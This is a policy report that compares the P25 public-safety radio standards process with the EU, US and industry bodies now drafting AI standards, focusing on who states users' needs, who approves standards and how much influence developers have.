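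Some agencies do allow only one brand, and PTIG gives two reasons why a system operator might do so. Maintaining several brands costs more, or the system may use features that only one manufacturer offers and that the standards do not cover. The second reason is the problem GAO described in 2007. The number of suppliers also does not measure how competitive the market is, since one of the 14 companies could make most of the sales.

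Even so, the defenders seem right on the central point. Users set out to make radios from different companies work together, and in many places those radios now do. This took much longer than anyone planned and required pressure from both Congress and federal grants.

### Encryption that users did not know was off

P25's standard encryption can keep a conversation private if the right people have the keys and switch it on. In 2007 GAO found that federal agencies such as the FBI encrypted their radio traffic but had no procedures for sharing keys with state and local responders. As a result, a local officer whose radio had the right encryption could still be unable to hear federal traffic.

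*Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, a 2011 USENIX Security Symposium paper by Sandy Clark, Matt Blaze and colleagues, describes a less obvious failure. The researchers listened to channels that federal agents used for surveillance and other sensitive work. The agents often transmitted unencrypted without noticing, and some of these transmissions identified informants.

The design of the radios made this easy. A user could leave the encryption switch in the wrong position, and its markings were not very clear. Colleagues whose radios were set to encrypt would still hear the unencrypted speech normally, so they had no reason to warn the user. If one member of a group lacked the key, the whole group might also switch to unencrypted speech so that person could take part. Clark and colleagues also found technical weaknesses in the protocol, including that it was unusually easy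 to jam, but nobody had to break the encryption to hear the agents.

The compliance tests would not have caught any of this. Under TIA's performance standard, testers turn encryption off for most measurements. The standard does set a 370-millisecond limit on the delay when a radio joins an encrypted call already in progress, compared with 125 milliseconds without encryption. The interoperability tests for trunked radios include one encryption case, "Call Privacy for Encrypted Call". The NX-5200 passed it on all three systems, which shows that the encryption works when it is on. None of the required tests checks whether a busy agent using the radio would notice that encryption is off.

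Users needed private conversations, but the laboratory requirement was only that the encryption function work. AI standards could have a similar gap, since a safeguard that works in the laboratory may do little good if the people relying on it can't tell when it has stopped working.

Since 2011 the standards have improved mainly in how they handle encryption keys. Newer versions let separate systems transfer keys to each other and let technicians load them more securely, according to PTIG. That should leave fewer users without the right key, although PTIG does not connect the work with the study. An agency can also program a channel to transmit only encrypted speech, so that users cannot turn encryption off on that channel. The standards still do not cover the radio's look and feel, so each manufacturer decides how plainly to show that encryption is off.

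## The bodies and procedures that now write AI standards

P25 lets radio users decide which needs go into the standards and whether to adopt the finished text. Several organisations are now writing AI standards, but none has a separate body of users to make those decisions. The European Union's procedure is the furthest along. Its standards support the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, and developers who follow them gain a legal advantage. In the United States, a committee has begun a standard on the risks of the most advanced models, and NIST is writing early drafts for standards bodies to take over. A new industry foundation is also working out how to assess AI systems.

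### From the AI Act to a request for standards

Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component in a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. The requirements for these systems in Articles 9 to 15 include risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. But the articles do not set an error rate for hiring software or list what its logs must record.

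Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and deliberately left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which the standards bodies can refuse. It sent the first AI request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They had until April 2025 to complete the work. In September 2024 they reported significant delays, and by then the final text of the Act had also replaced the proposal. The Commission repealed its first request and issued another, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*.

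The new request kept the same ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

The request serves roughly the same purpose as the first two steps of the P25 process, in which users state a need and the Steering Committee decides whether to include it. But the needs it lists come from legislation rather than from the people who will use the systems. It also gave all ten subjects the same deadline, so it did not rank them.

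*Article 40* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum of outside interests when it prepares a standardisation request. The forum did not yet exist in June 2025, so the Commission consulted other stakeholder organisations and a board of national representatives. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. Its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. Members can advise on future requests but do not vote on the standards.

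### Drafting in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about this work.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems, but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once. The Commission told the Ombudsman that taking part early helps it find faults that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard.

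Drafters have to choose their verbs carefully. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A developer who ignores a "should" still conforms. Each harmonised standard also has an annex, Annex Z, that matches its requirements to the articles of the law they support. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match weakens the legal protection and makes lawsuits more likely.

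JTC 21 can adopt an international standard instead of writing its own if the standard fits the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, did not fit. According to a European Commission Q&A page, its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

When a draft is ready, national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it in a public enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. These stages correspond to the ballot in TR-8, the industry committee that writes the official P25 text.

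### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025, with both deadlines missed and the high-risk duties due to begin the following August, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish drafting six of the most delayed standards before the working groups saw them for final comments. A draft would also skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive outcome. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

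One objection to the small group is that consensus depends on people being able to object while the text can still change. A working group that receives a nearly finished draft "for information and final comments" has less chance to object in time than one that writes the draft itself.

Skipping the vote has a more serious effect, because CEN and CENELEC would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a consumer group noticed that a draft on human oversight ignored a common way for oversight to fail, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the first version with that gap. If the Commission accepted that version, developers who followed it would have the law's protection in the meantime.

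CEN and CENELEC defend the package as exceptional and temporary. They consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent social interests in standards work, and every draft still goes through a public enquiry. JTC 21 is supposed to start work on the next version immediately after publication. These are real safeguards, but none requires anyone to fix a known fault before developers start using the standard.

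EN 18286, the first standard to appear, does not seem to have used the whole shortcut. It was about to enter its enquiry when the boards made their decision, and its formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Review and citation

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains its legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission first reviews the text and cites it only if it is satisfied.

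Bisconti and Galisai describe independent consultants, appointed by the Commission, who check a standard's annex against the law, but for the AI Act the Commission has decided to rely on its own staff. The staff check whether the standard gives the protection the law requires and meets the terms of the request. If it does both, the Commission cannot interfere with the technical content. After the standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still file a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

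The Commission's decision to accept or refuse a standard is the step in the AI procedures most like the P25 Steering Committee's final vote. Both bodies rule on a text that others have written, and a refused text still exists but lacks the status that makes it valuable. However, the Commission checks whether a standard fits the law, while the Steering Committee's members come from the agencies that will have to rely on the radios.

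So far, only EN 18286 has been both adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but a developer who followed it before the citation took effect had useful guidance and no legal protection.

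EN 18286 covers quality management, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. All the other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act*. The request for all ten expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

### What the presumption of conformity does

Under the Act, software that ranks job applicants must keep logs. Without a harmonised standard, a company selling such software has to design its own logging method and be ready to defend it to the authorities. If the company follows a cited standard on logging, the authorities must presume that the logs meet the legal requirement. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

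The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a company that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption that its training data complies. The company still has a duty to comply with the law, and an authority can still show that its system breaks it. The standard is voluntary, so a developer can prove compliance in another way, though probably with more work.

The shift in the burden of proof could matter more for AI than for most products, because it is very hard to show how an AI system will behave in untested situations. If neither the developer nor the authority can prove its case, the side without the burden of proof wins. A weak standard could therefore make the law harder to enforce than having no standard.

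Many developers will also assess their own systems. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside assessment. The developer of the hiring software would check its own product, which would then be presumed to comply with the Act.

For AI inside regulated products, whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor can depend on the standards it follows. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or an official substitute, covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Following EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers the developer's quality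 management and not those requirements.

The radio equipment industry has already had this problem. Adam Leon Smith writes in a newsletter that manufacturers had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all had to plan for expensive outside assessment.

### Why the standards are late

Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The subjects are complex, and the standards bodies have limited resources. JTC 21 is unusually large and its members have very different backgrounds, which makes consensus slow. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

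Bisconti and Galisai explain the technical difficulties. A standard needs a method that independent testers can apply with consistent results, but the same AI model can give different answers to the same question. Developers also update their models, so a test at launch may soon be out of date. And a general standard cannot set one error rate for every use, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that general standards should define the methods and separate standards for each sector set the thresholds. That seems sensible, but it means writing more standards.

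Standards in other fields also run late. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade, and suggests that AI may be harder to standardize than cement.

The EU responded by postponing the duties, and cited the delayed standards among its reasons in the 2026 regulation. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the duties moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties would have begun.

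The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will still begin and developers will have to show compliance without them.

Under the European Union's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), the Commission can instead write "common specifications" itself in certain cases, for example when the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver. A similar fallback, interim standards from NIST, helped speed up P25 after 2005. The European fallback has not had the same visible effect, and in July 2026 the regulation listed common specifications among the late items.

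The same regulation adds to the workload by requiring the Commission to request further documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. These documents are supposed to build on the Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act allows harmonised standards for these duties too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

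Independent experts wrote the code in a process that the Commission organised. Because the code did not go through a standards committee or a vote of national bodies, it was ready much faster, in July 2025, just before the duties began.

Part of the code deals with the largest risks from the most capable models. In Commitment 8, for example, a developer agrees to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

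This is close to what a management system standard would require, but the wording leaves much open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report devoted to interpreting the commitment. It applies the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, examines practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a detailed checklist. Standards often need guidance too, but a developer would normally expect a standard to contain most of the checklist.

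The main legal difference is that the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the authorities do not have to start by assuming that a developer that follows it complies. The developer can still cite the code as evidence of compliance if the Commission has found it adequate. The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that codes have only "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code covers the duties.

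The most capable models therefore fall under a code, which is less formal than a standard. That may be reasonable, since the technology changes quickly and a code is easier to revise. It also means that no standards body has had to reach consensus on what the developers of these models should do.

### INCITS 5942 and frontier AI

An accredited American standards developer, the International Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), has started on that problem. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) announced INCITS project 5942, an effort to write a framework for managing risks unique to "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement's examples of such risks are help with advanced cyberattacks and with biological threats.

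The project was then at an early stage, and the standard had no publication year yet. ANSI was inviting people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The project's public supporters included Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Meserole also led a session on the subject at an ANSI conference in July. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers on AI that day discussed how to set requirements when there is little evidence about how often failures occur. One approach is to use capability thresholds, where a developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon, and adds safeguards once it can. Participants also considered how to write standards that won't quickly become outdated, and how to assess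 systems that change after the assessment.

The AI speakers at the conference came mainly from developers, security organisations, NIST and a university. None was listed as coming from a hospital, a bank or any other organisation that mainly uses AI. The programme is weak evidence about who will write the standard, and the committee is open to anyone with an interest. But no group like P25's User Needs Working Group is collecting users' needs for the committee before it starts.

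A finished INCITS standard would not be legally binding by itself, but federal agencies could use it in regulations or purchases, and companies could write it into contracts. AI standards do not yet have an equivalent of the federal grants that made P25 hard for manufacturers to ignore.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to make the existing standards process faster and more open. Under its pilot "zero drafts" project, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and then writes and publishes a full draft. After more comments, it submits the text to a standards body, which treats it as a starting point.

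People can comment by email or at listening sessions, so they don't need to join a committee or travel to its meetings. NIST offered four topics: documenting models and datasets, testing AI systems, dealing with the risks of synthetic content, and common terms for the parts of an AI system. In March 2026 it was working on two of them.

In P25, too, APIC's task groups do much of the drafting before the text reaches TR-8, but the text goes back to the users at the end. NIST gives its draft to the standards body, which can rewrite or drop it, and NIST becomes one participant among many. People whose comments shaped the draft have no vote on whether those changes are kept.

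NIST and its stakeholders also sorted possible standards by urgency and by whether the science is ready, while the European request does not rank them. Terminology and testing methods are in the top group. Conformity assessment is in the next group, for subjects that need more scientific work first. Explaining why a model produces a given output needs "significant foundational work". Sorting this way helps keep plans realistic, since a committee can rank a need highly and still have no good way to write the standard.

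### The Appia Foundation

Appia has started work on conformity assessment. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced Appia in June 2026 to turn general standards and laws into criteria that an assessor can check. One layer of Appia's specifications will cover requirements and guidance, and a second will cover how to carry out assessments.

The central idea is that evidence should pass along the supply chain. If a software company builds a hospital tool on another developer's model, that developer would show once that the model meets the relevant criteria. The software company would reuse that evidence and assess only what it had added, and the hospital would receive both sets of results.

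This could save a lot of repeated work, and it might give deployers information they now struggle to get. Deciding which evidence still holds further along the chain is difficult. A model that behaves well in a general test may behave differently when the hospital tool gives it new instructions and access to patient records.

Appia's 13 founding members include the AI developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as companies that buy AI or build it into other products, such as Mastercard and Siemens. Deployers have therefore been represented from the start, though by large companies. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, argues that people subject to AI decisions about loans, schools and jobs deserve to know that the systems meet sound criteria, but none of the founding members represents those people.

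The specifications will be voluntary. If they become binding in practice, it will probably be through contracts or insurance. Armilla AI, another member, expects shared criteria to make AI systems easier to insure. An insurer that required an Appia assessment could have much the same effect as a hospital that buys only certified equipment.

### Who can refuse the finished text

None of these five routes has a separate user body that can approve or refuse the result. Users can take part in most of them by applying to join JTC 21 or INCITS, commenting on a zero draft, or becoming members of Appia. But if the other participants outvote or ignore them, they have no later chance to stop the text.

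The European process for harmonised standards is the closest to P25, because the Commission can refuse a text after the standards bodies have finished it. The Commission broadly acts for the public, and it answers to elected institutions in a way that the P25 Steering Committee does not. However, its review is not designed to catch a standard that matches the Act's wording but is of little use to a hospital that has to supervise an AI system.

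| Route | Who states needs | Who ranks them | Who drafts | Who approves | Who tests | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | Public safety agencies | Steering Committee | APIC, then TR-8 | TR-8, then the Steering Committee | Recognised laboratories, some owned by manufacturers | Federal grants and agencies' tenders |
| European harmonised standards | EU legislators; the Commission turns the Act into a request | No ranking in the request | JTC 21 | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The developer or an outside body, depending on the system | Presumption of conformity |
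| EU code of practice | EU legislators, through the Act | The experts who drafted it | Independent experts | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | Mainly the developer, under the Commission's supervision | Legal duties that the code helps developers meet |
| INCITS 5942 | Participants in the committee | The committee | The committee | INCITS, under accredited procedures | Not yet settled | Nothing automatic; regulators or buyers could require it |
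| NIST zero drafts | NIST and the people who comment | NIST, with stakeholders | NIST, then a standards body | The standards body | Depends on the final standard | None until a standards body adopts the text |
| Appia | Member organisations | Member organisations | Member organisations | The foundation, under its own rules | Assessors who use its criteria | Contracts, and possibly insurance |

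## Who states and ranks the needs: users, affected people and developers

It is hard to say who should sit on an AI counterpart of the P25 Steering Committee. In P25, the people who state the needs also buy the radios and depend on them, but with AI those roles usually belong to different people, who may want different things.

### Why radio users can speak together

The United States has tens of thousands of police, fire and ambulance agencies, so P25 has many users, though far fewer than chatbots have. But these users were already organised through associations such as APCO, and their work is similar enough that a committee of 21 can plausibly represent them.

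Project 25's users are also professionals. A dispatcher uses the radio system on every shift and can describe what went wrong on the last one. Many agencies have technicians who can restate that complaint in terms an engineer can use and attend standards meetings as part of their jobs.

Manufacturers also have good reason to listen to the agencies, because a single county can spend millions of dollars on radios. The users suffer when the equipment fails. A fire chief who accepts an unreliable radio to save money puts the department's own crews at risk, so fire departments are fairly trustworthy judges of how much reliability is worth paying for.

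The P25 process still does not represent everyone the radios affect. When federal agents unknowingly transmitted without encryption, some of the transmissions identified informants, who had not chosen the radios and had no seat on any committee. Journalists who listen to police channels may want less encryption than the police do. These conflicts are fairly narrow, because a radio that works well for a firefighter usually also helps the person in the burning building.

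### Four groups in place of one

For AI, at least four groups could claim the users' seats, and none of them meets all of P25's conditions.

| Group | Organised to state needs? | Chooses and pays? | Bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers, such as hospitals and banks | Partly, through trade associations | Yes | Some of it, through lawsuits, fines and lost business |
| Consumers | Weakly, through consumer bodies | Usually chooses, may pay little or nothing | Yes |
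| Affected people, such as loan applicants | Rarely, except for workers in unions | No | Yes |
| Governments | Yes | Yes, when they buy AI | Some of it, but citizens bear much of the rest |

Deployers are the closest equivalent to P25's users. A hospital knows how its nurses use a tool on night shifts, and the developer probably doesn't. But deployers have less in common than fire departments do, since a bank and a hospital may use the same model and worry about different failures.

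Consumers know when a chatbot has annoyed them, but a single consumer can't tell a rare mistake from a common one, or threaten a developer with the loss of a large contract. Somebody has to collect many people's experiences and turn them into a need that a committee can use.

Affected people have a harder time stating their needs. The P25 process usually starts when an agency notices that something is missing and tells the working group. But a job applicant may never learn that software discarded their application, in which case they can't report it. Someone else, such as a researcher, a trade union or a body that enforces equality law, has to look for these failures.

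Governments are organised and buy a lot of technology, but it matters which part of a government states the needs. A benefits office that uses AI to detect fraud is a deployer. It saves money when the system catches fraud, while claimants suffer much of the harm from false accusations. A regulator or a data protection authority would probably state different needs.

### When a deployer's need harms someone else

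Suppose an employer with five vacancies receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people who could do the job well. Its ranking software wrongly discards half of those 200. The employer still fills all five jobs from the remaining 100 good candidates, so it has little reason to pay for better software, but the 100 it discarded have lost a fair chance. If the software makes this mistake more often with older applicants, the employer may not notice that either.

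An employer in this position would probably ask a standards committee for speed, a low price and easy installation, and would rank a low rate of wrongful rejection below these. The employer could be honest about its needs and still rank them this way.

In other cases, meeting a user's need creates a hazard. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may have a legitimate business need for a model that writes working attack code without refusing. But the same capability would help criminals, whose victims would not be the firm's clients. A committee of such firms would genuinely consist of users, but it could still put capability first.

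Deployers do look after other people when harming them would also hurt the deployer, as hospitals do when they fear lawsuits. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the systems, and to send the results to the authorities. Uuk reports that the European Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

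Together, such assessments could give a committee a useful record of possible harms to people who would never write to it. But each deployer assesses its own use of the system, so the record will probably be least reliable where the deployer gains from the harm.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

The best-known figures on who writes Europe's AI standards come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying. In January 2025 it counted 143 participants in JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's harmonised standards. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Academics made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent.

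Almost a quarter of the business members were from American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Together, these four companies had at least 13 members, about as many as all the civil society members combined.

The Observatory had to identify the members itself, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the count missed at least 57 people. With exactly 200 experts, the business share would be 39 per cent if none of the missing people came from companies or consultancies, and 68 per cent if all of them did.

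In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it instead cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire's results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The committee may have changed in between, but the word "independents" could also explain much of the difference. A self-employed consultant might choose that label on a questionnaire, while the Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. If all 24 of the Observatory's consultancy members were counted as outside industry, the share outside industry would rise from 45 to 62 per cent. The Commission does not say how many experts answered the questionnaire, so its figure is no more reliable than the Observatory's.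 A list of members with their employers and, for consultants, their clients would settle the matter.

### Trade unions, consumers and small firms

European law sets criteria for organisations that represent weaker interests in standards work. The EU partly funds the four organisations that meet these criteria. All four follow JTC 21, but some do much more there than others.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU funding a year, all standards work |
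|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

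These roles are significant. SBS, for example, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, so far the only standard cited for the Act. But SBS represents businesses, some of which build AI, and the other three organisations have to use this money to cover everything from toys to machinery.

Of the groups in the European process, ETUC and ANEC most resemble P25's user associations. They have permanent staff and can collect complaints from people who would never attend a meeting. Workers are probably the easiest affected people to organise, since they have unions and often know which software their employer uses.

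Both bodies try to help outsiders follow the work. ETUC provides the secretariat for a public newsletter on AI standards. One issue, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), describes a checklist that ANEC presented in October 2025 for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights. Such a checklist could serve some of the purpose of P25's list of user needs, because a committee member can use it to show what a draft is missing.

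Other groups take part without this status. The Commission names 5Rights (which works on children's rights online), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit. It acknowledges that the four funded organisations still struggle with the length of the work, its cost and a shortage of people who understand standards.

People with disabilities face a further barrier. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a hearing in March 2026 that the standards system is often inaccessible to them, particularly at national level. His remarks appear in a summary by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, so a barrier at national level can keep someone out of the European work altogether.

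Moledo del Río argued that the EU should not outsource standards that support its laws to the standards bodies at all, and that an accountable body with balanced membership should develop them. Three years earlier, Christine Galvagna (2023) raised a related doubt in *Inclusive AI governance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on civil society and AI standards. She argued that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights.

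In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) calls for more unions and civil society groups in standards work, but insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or interfere with collective bargaining. A union might therefore want a standard to specify what a workplace monitoring system records, but want to negotiate with the employer over whether to use the system at all.

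P25 never faced this objection in the same form, because nobody seriously thought a legislature should choose the signal between two radios. For AI, some needs are claims about rights, and a committee that treated them as ordinary user needs could trade them against cost.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the people writing the standards, along with the minutes and working documents, and it wanted consultants to have to disclose their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work.

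On 26 September 2025, European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry, which the Commission cites as case 2025/1974/MIK. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explained why membership matters more here than for most standards. Besides technical choices, the drafters have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. The Court of Justice had also ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Anjinho therefore questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how.

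The Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted a duty to monitor the work and review the results, and pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on matters including who takes part. But it maintained that both are private organisations responsible for their own internal rules.

The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Until then, it argued, the public has no overriding right to see drafts or minutes, and releasing them would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

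Even if the legal argument is correct, the drafters have already made their choices by the time a standard is cited and the public can read it. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but commenters will not know who proposed a weak clause or which alternatives the drafters rejected.

The Commission had a better answer to the proposal that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their knowledge. But the Commission could oppose that rule and still support a public list of members and their employers, since people can disclose a conflict and still take part. On disclosure, it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

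The Commission also defended industry's central role on the grounds that private companies are the main "users" of harmonised standards, by which it meant companies that follow a standard to show that their products comply. In P25, a user is someone who carries the radio. The users' seats on a committee would go to industry under the first meaning and to the people who use the products under the second, so anyone borrowing from P25 should check which meaning a committee is using.

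Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more people. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open, and she asked for a meeting before 16 June.

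Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press for more transparency and made several suggestions. On 27 November the European Ombudsman presented the result as a request that the Commission "enhance transparency" around the AI standards.

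The Observatory therefore lost its claim that the Commission had behaved improperly but got some support on openness. The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so the finding does not show that JTC 21 has the right members. The Ombudsman's suggestions are also not binding.

Legislation may change some of this. The Commission named balanced participation among the "major challenges" for European standards in its consultation text, reproduced in ECOS's *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation* (2025). In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation to replace the current one. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the proposal's main parts. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) highlights a faster process and more representation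 for smaller companies.

Bringing in more small companies would make the committees less dependent on the largest developers, but would not by itself bring in affected people, such as rejected job applicants. Faster procedures can also reduce participation, because volunteers and small organisations are likely to be the first to fall behind. At another hearing, summarised in EESC's *Expert hearing*, Jan Rempala of the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that the slow citation of standards raises companies' costs. ANEC agrees that standards should arrive on time but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

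### What developers know

Developers have a strong claim to a large part in this work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for the largest developers, made this case in a comment on NIST's outline for an AI testing standard. It compared an advanced general-purpose model with software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a committee can list its likely failures fairly easily. The capabilities and risks of a general-purpose model are much harder to list in advance because it accepts almost any request.

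Most of the people who have watched such a model fail in training and testing work for its developer. Without them, a committee might ask for something impossible, such as a model that never makes a mistake, or write a test that is easy to pass for the wrong reason.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what the company thinks an evaluation of an advanced model should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers tried to draw out its abilities and what resources they had. These details can change the result, since a model might fail to break into a computer when it can only write text but succeed when it can run programs and try again. A hospital representative might not think to ask which version the testers used.

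Developers also control access to their models. Outside testers may need an unreleased model or a version without its usual safeguards, and a developer that helped write the test may be more willing to provide one. As a good example of what cooperation can achieve, OpenAI reports that its work with the American and British government AI institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, though this is the company's own account.

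The Forum's comment also contains a good argument for consulting people other than developers, who know a great deal about their models but much less about hospitals or viruses. The Forum asks NIST to separate tests of models from tests of the systems built on them, because some risks depend on context and appear only in the finished application. For biological threats, it wants virologists and other scientists with laboratory experience to take part.

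### How developers could weaken a standard

The main objection is that an influential company can steer a committee towards requirements it already meets. For example, "The developer shall have a process for evaluating dangerous capabilities" is easy to satisfy and audit, whereas "The model shall give dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts" could delay a product. A committee with a deadline and many developers in it may find technical reasons to prefer the process requirement, some of which will be valid.

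The Frontier Model Forum recommended that NIST's standard draw on the practices in its own technical reports, which cover outside assessment as well as internal testing. This is normal, since standards are often based on what the best companies already do. But a standard that consists largely of its authors' current practice will have the same gaps as that practice.

The choice of a measure can matter as much as the limit, as another of the Forum's requests shows. The Forum wants the standard to explain "marginal risk", the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools people already have. The idea is sensible, because a developer shouldn't take the blame for information that anyone can find in a library.

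The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack was 1 per cent before AI models could help, and is 2 per cent now that five equally capable models are on sale. Together, the five have doubled the risk. But if an attacker could switch to another model, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each developer could report a marginal risk close to zero. The Forum suggests comparison with "other available applications and resources", which could include rival models. A committee of users might accept marginal risk but insist on a fixed baseline from before the models appeared.

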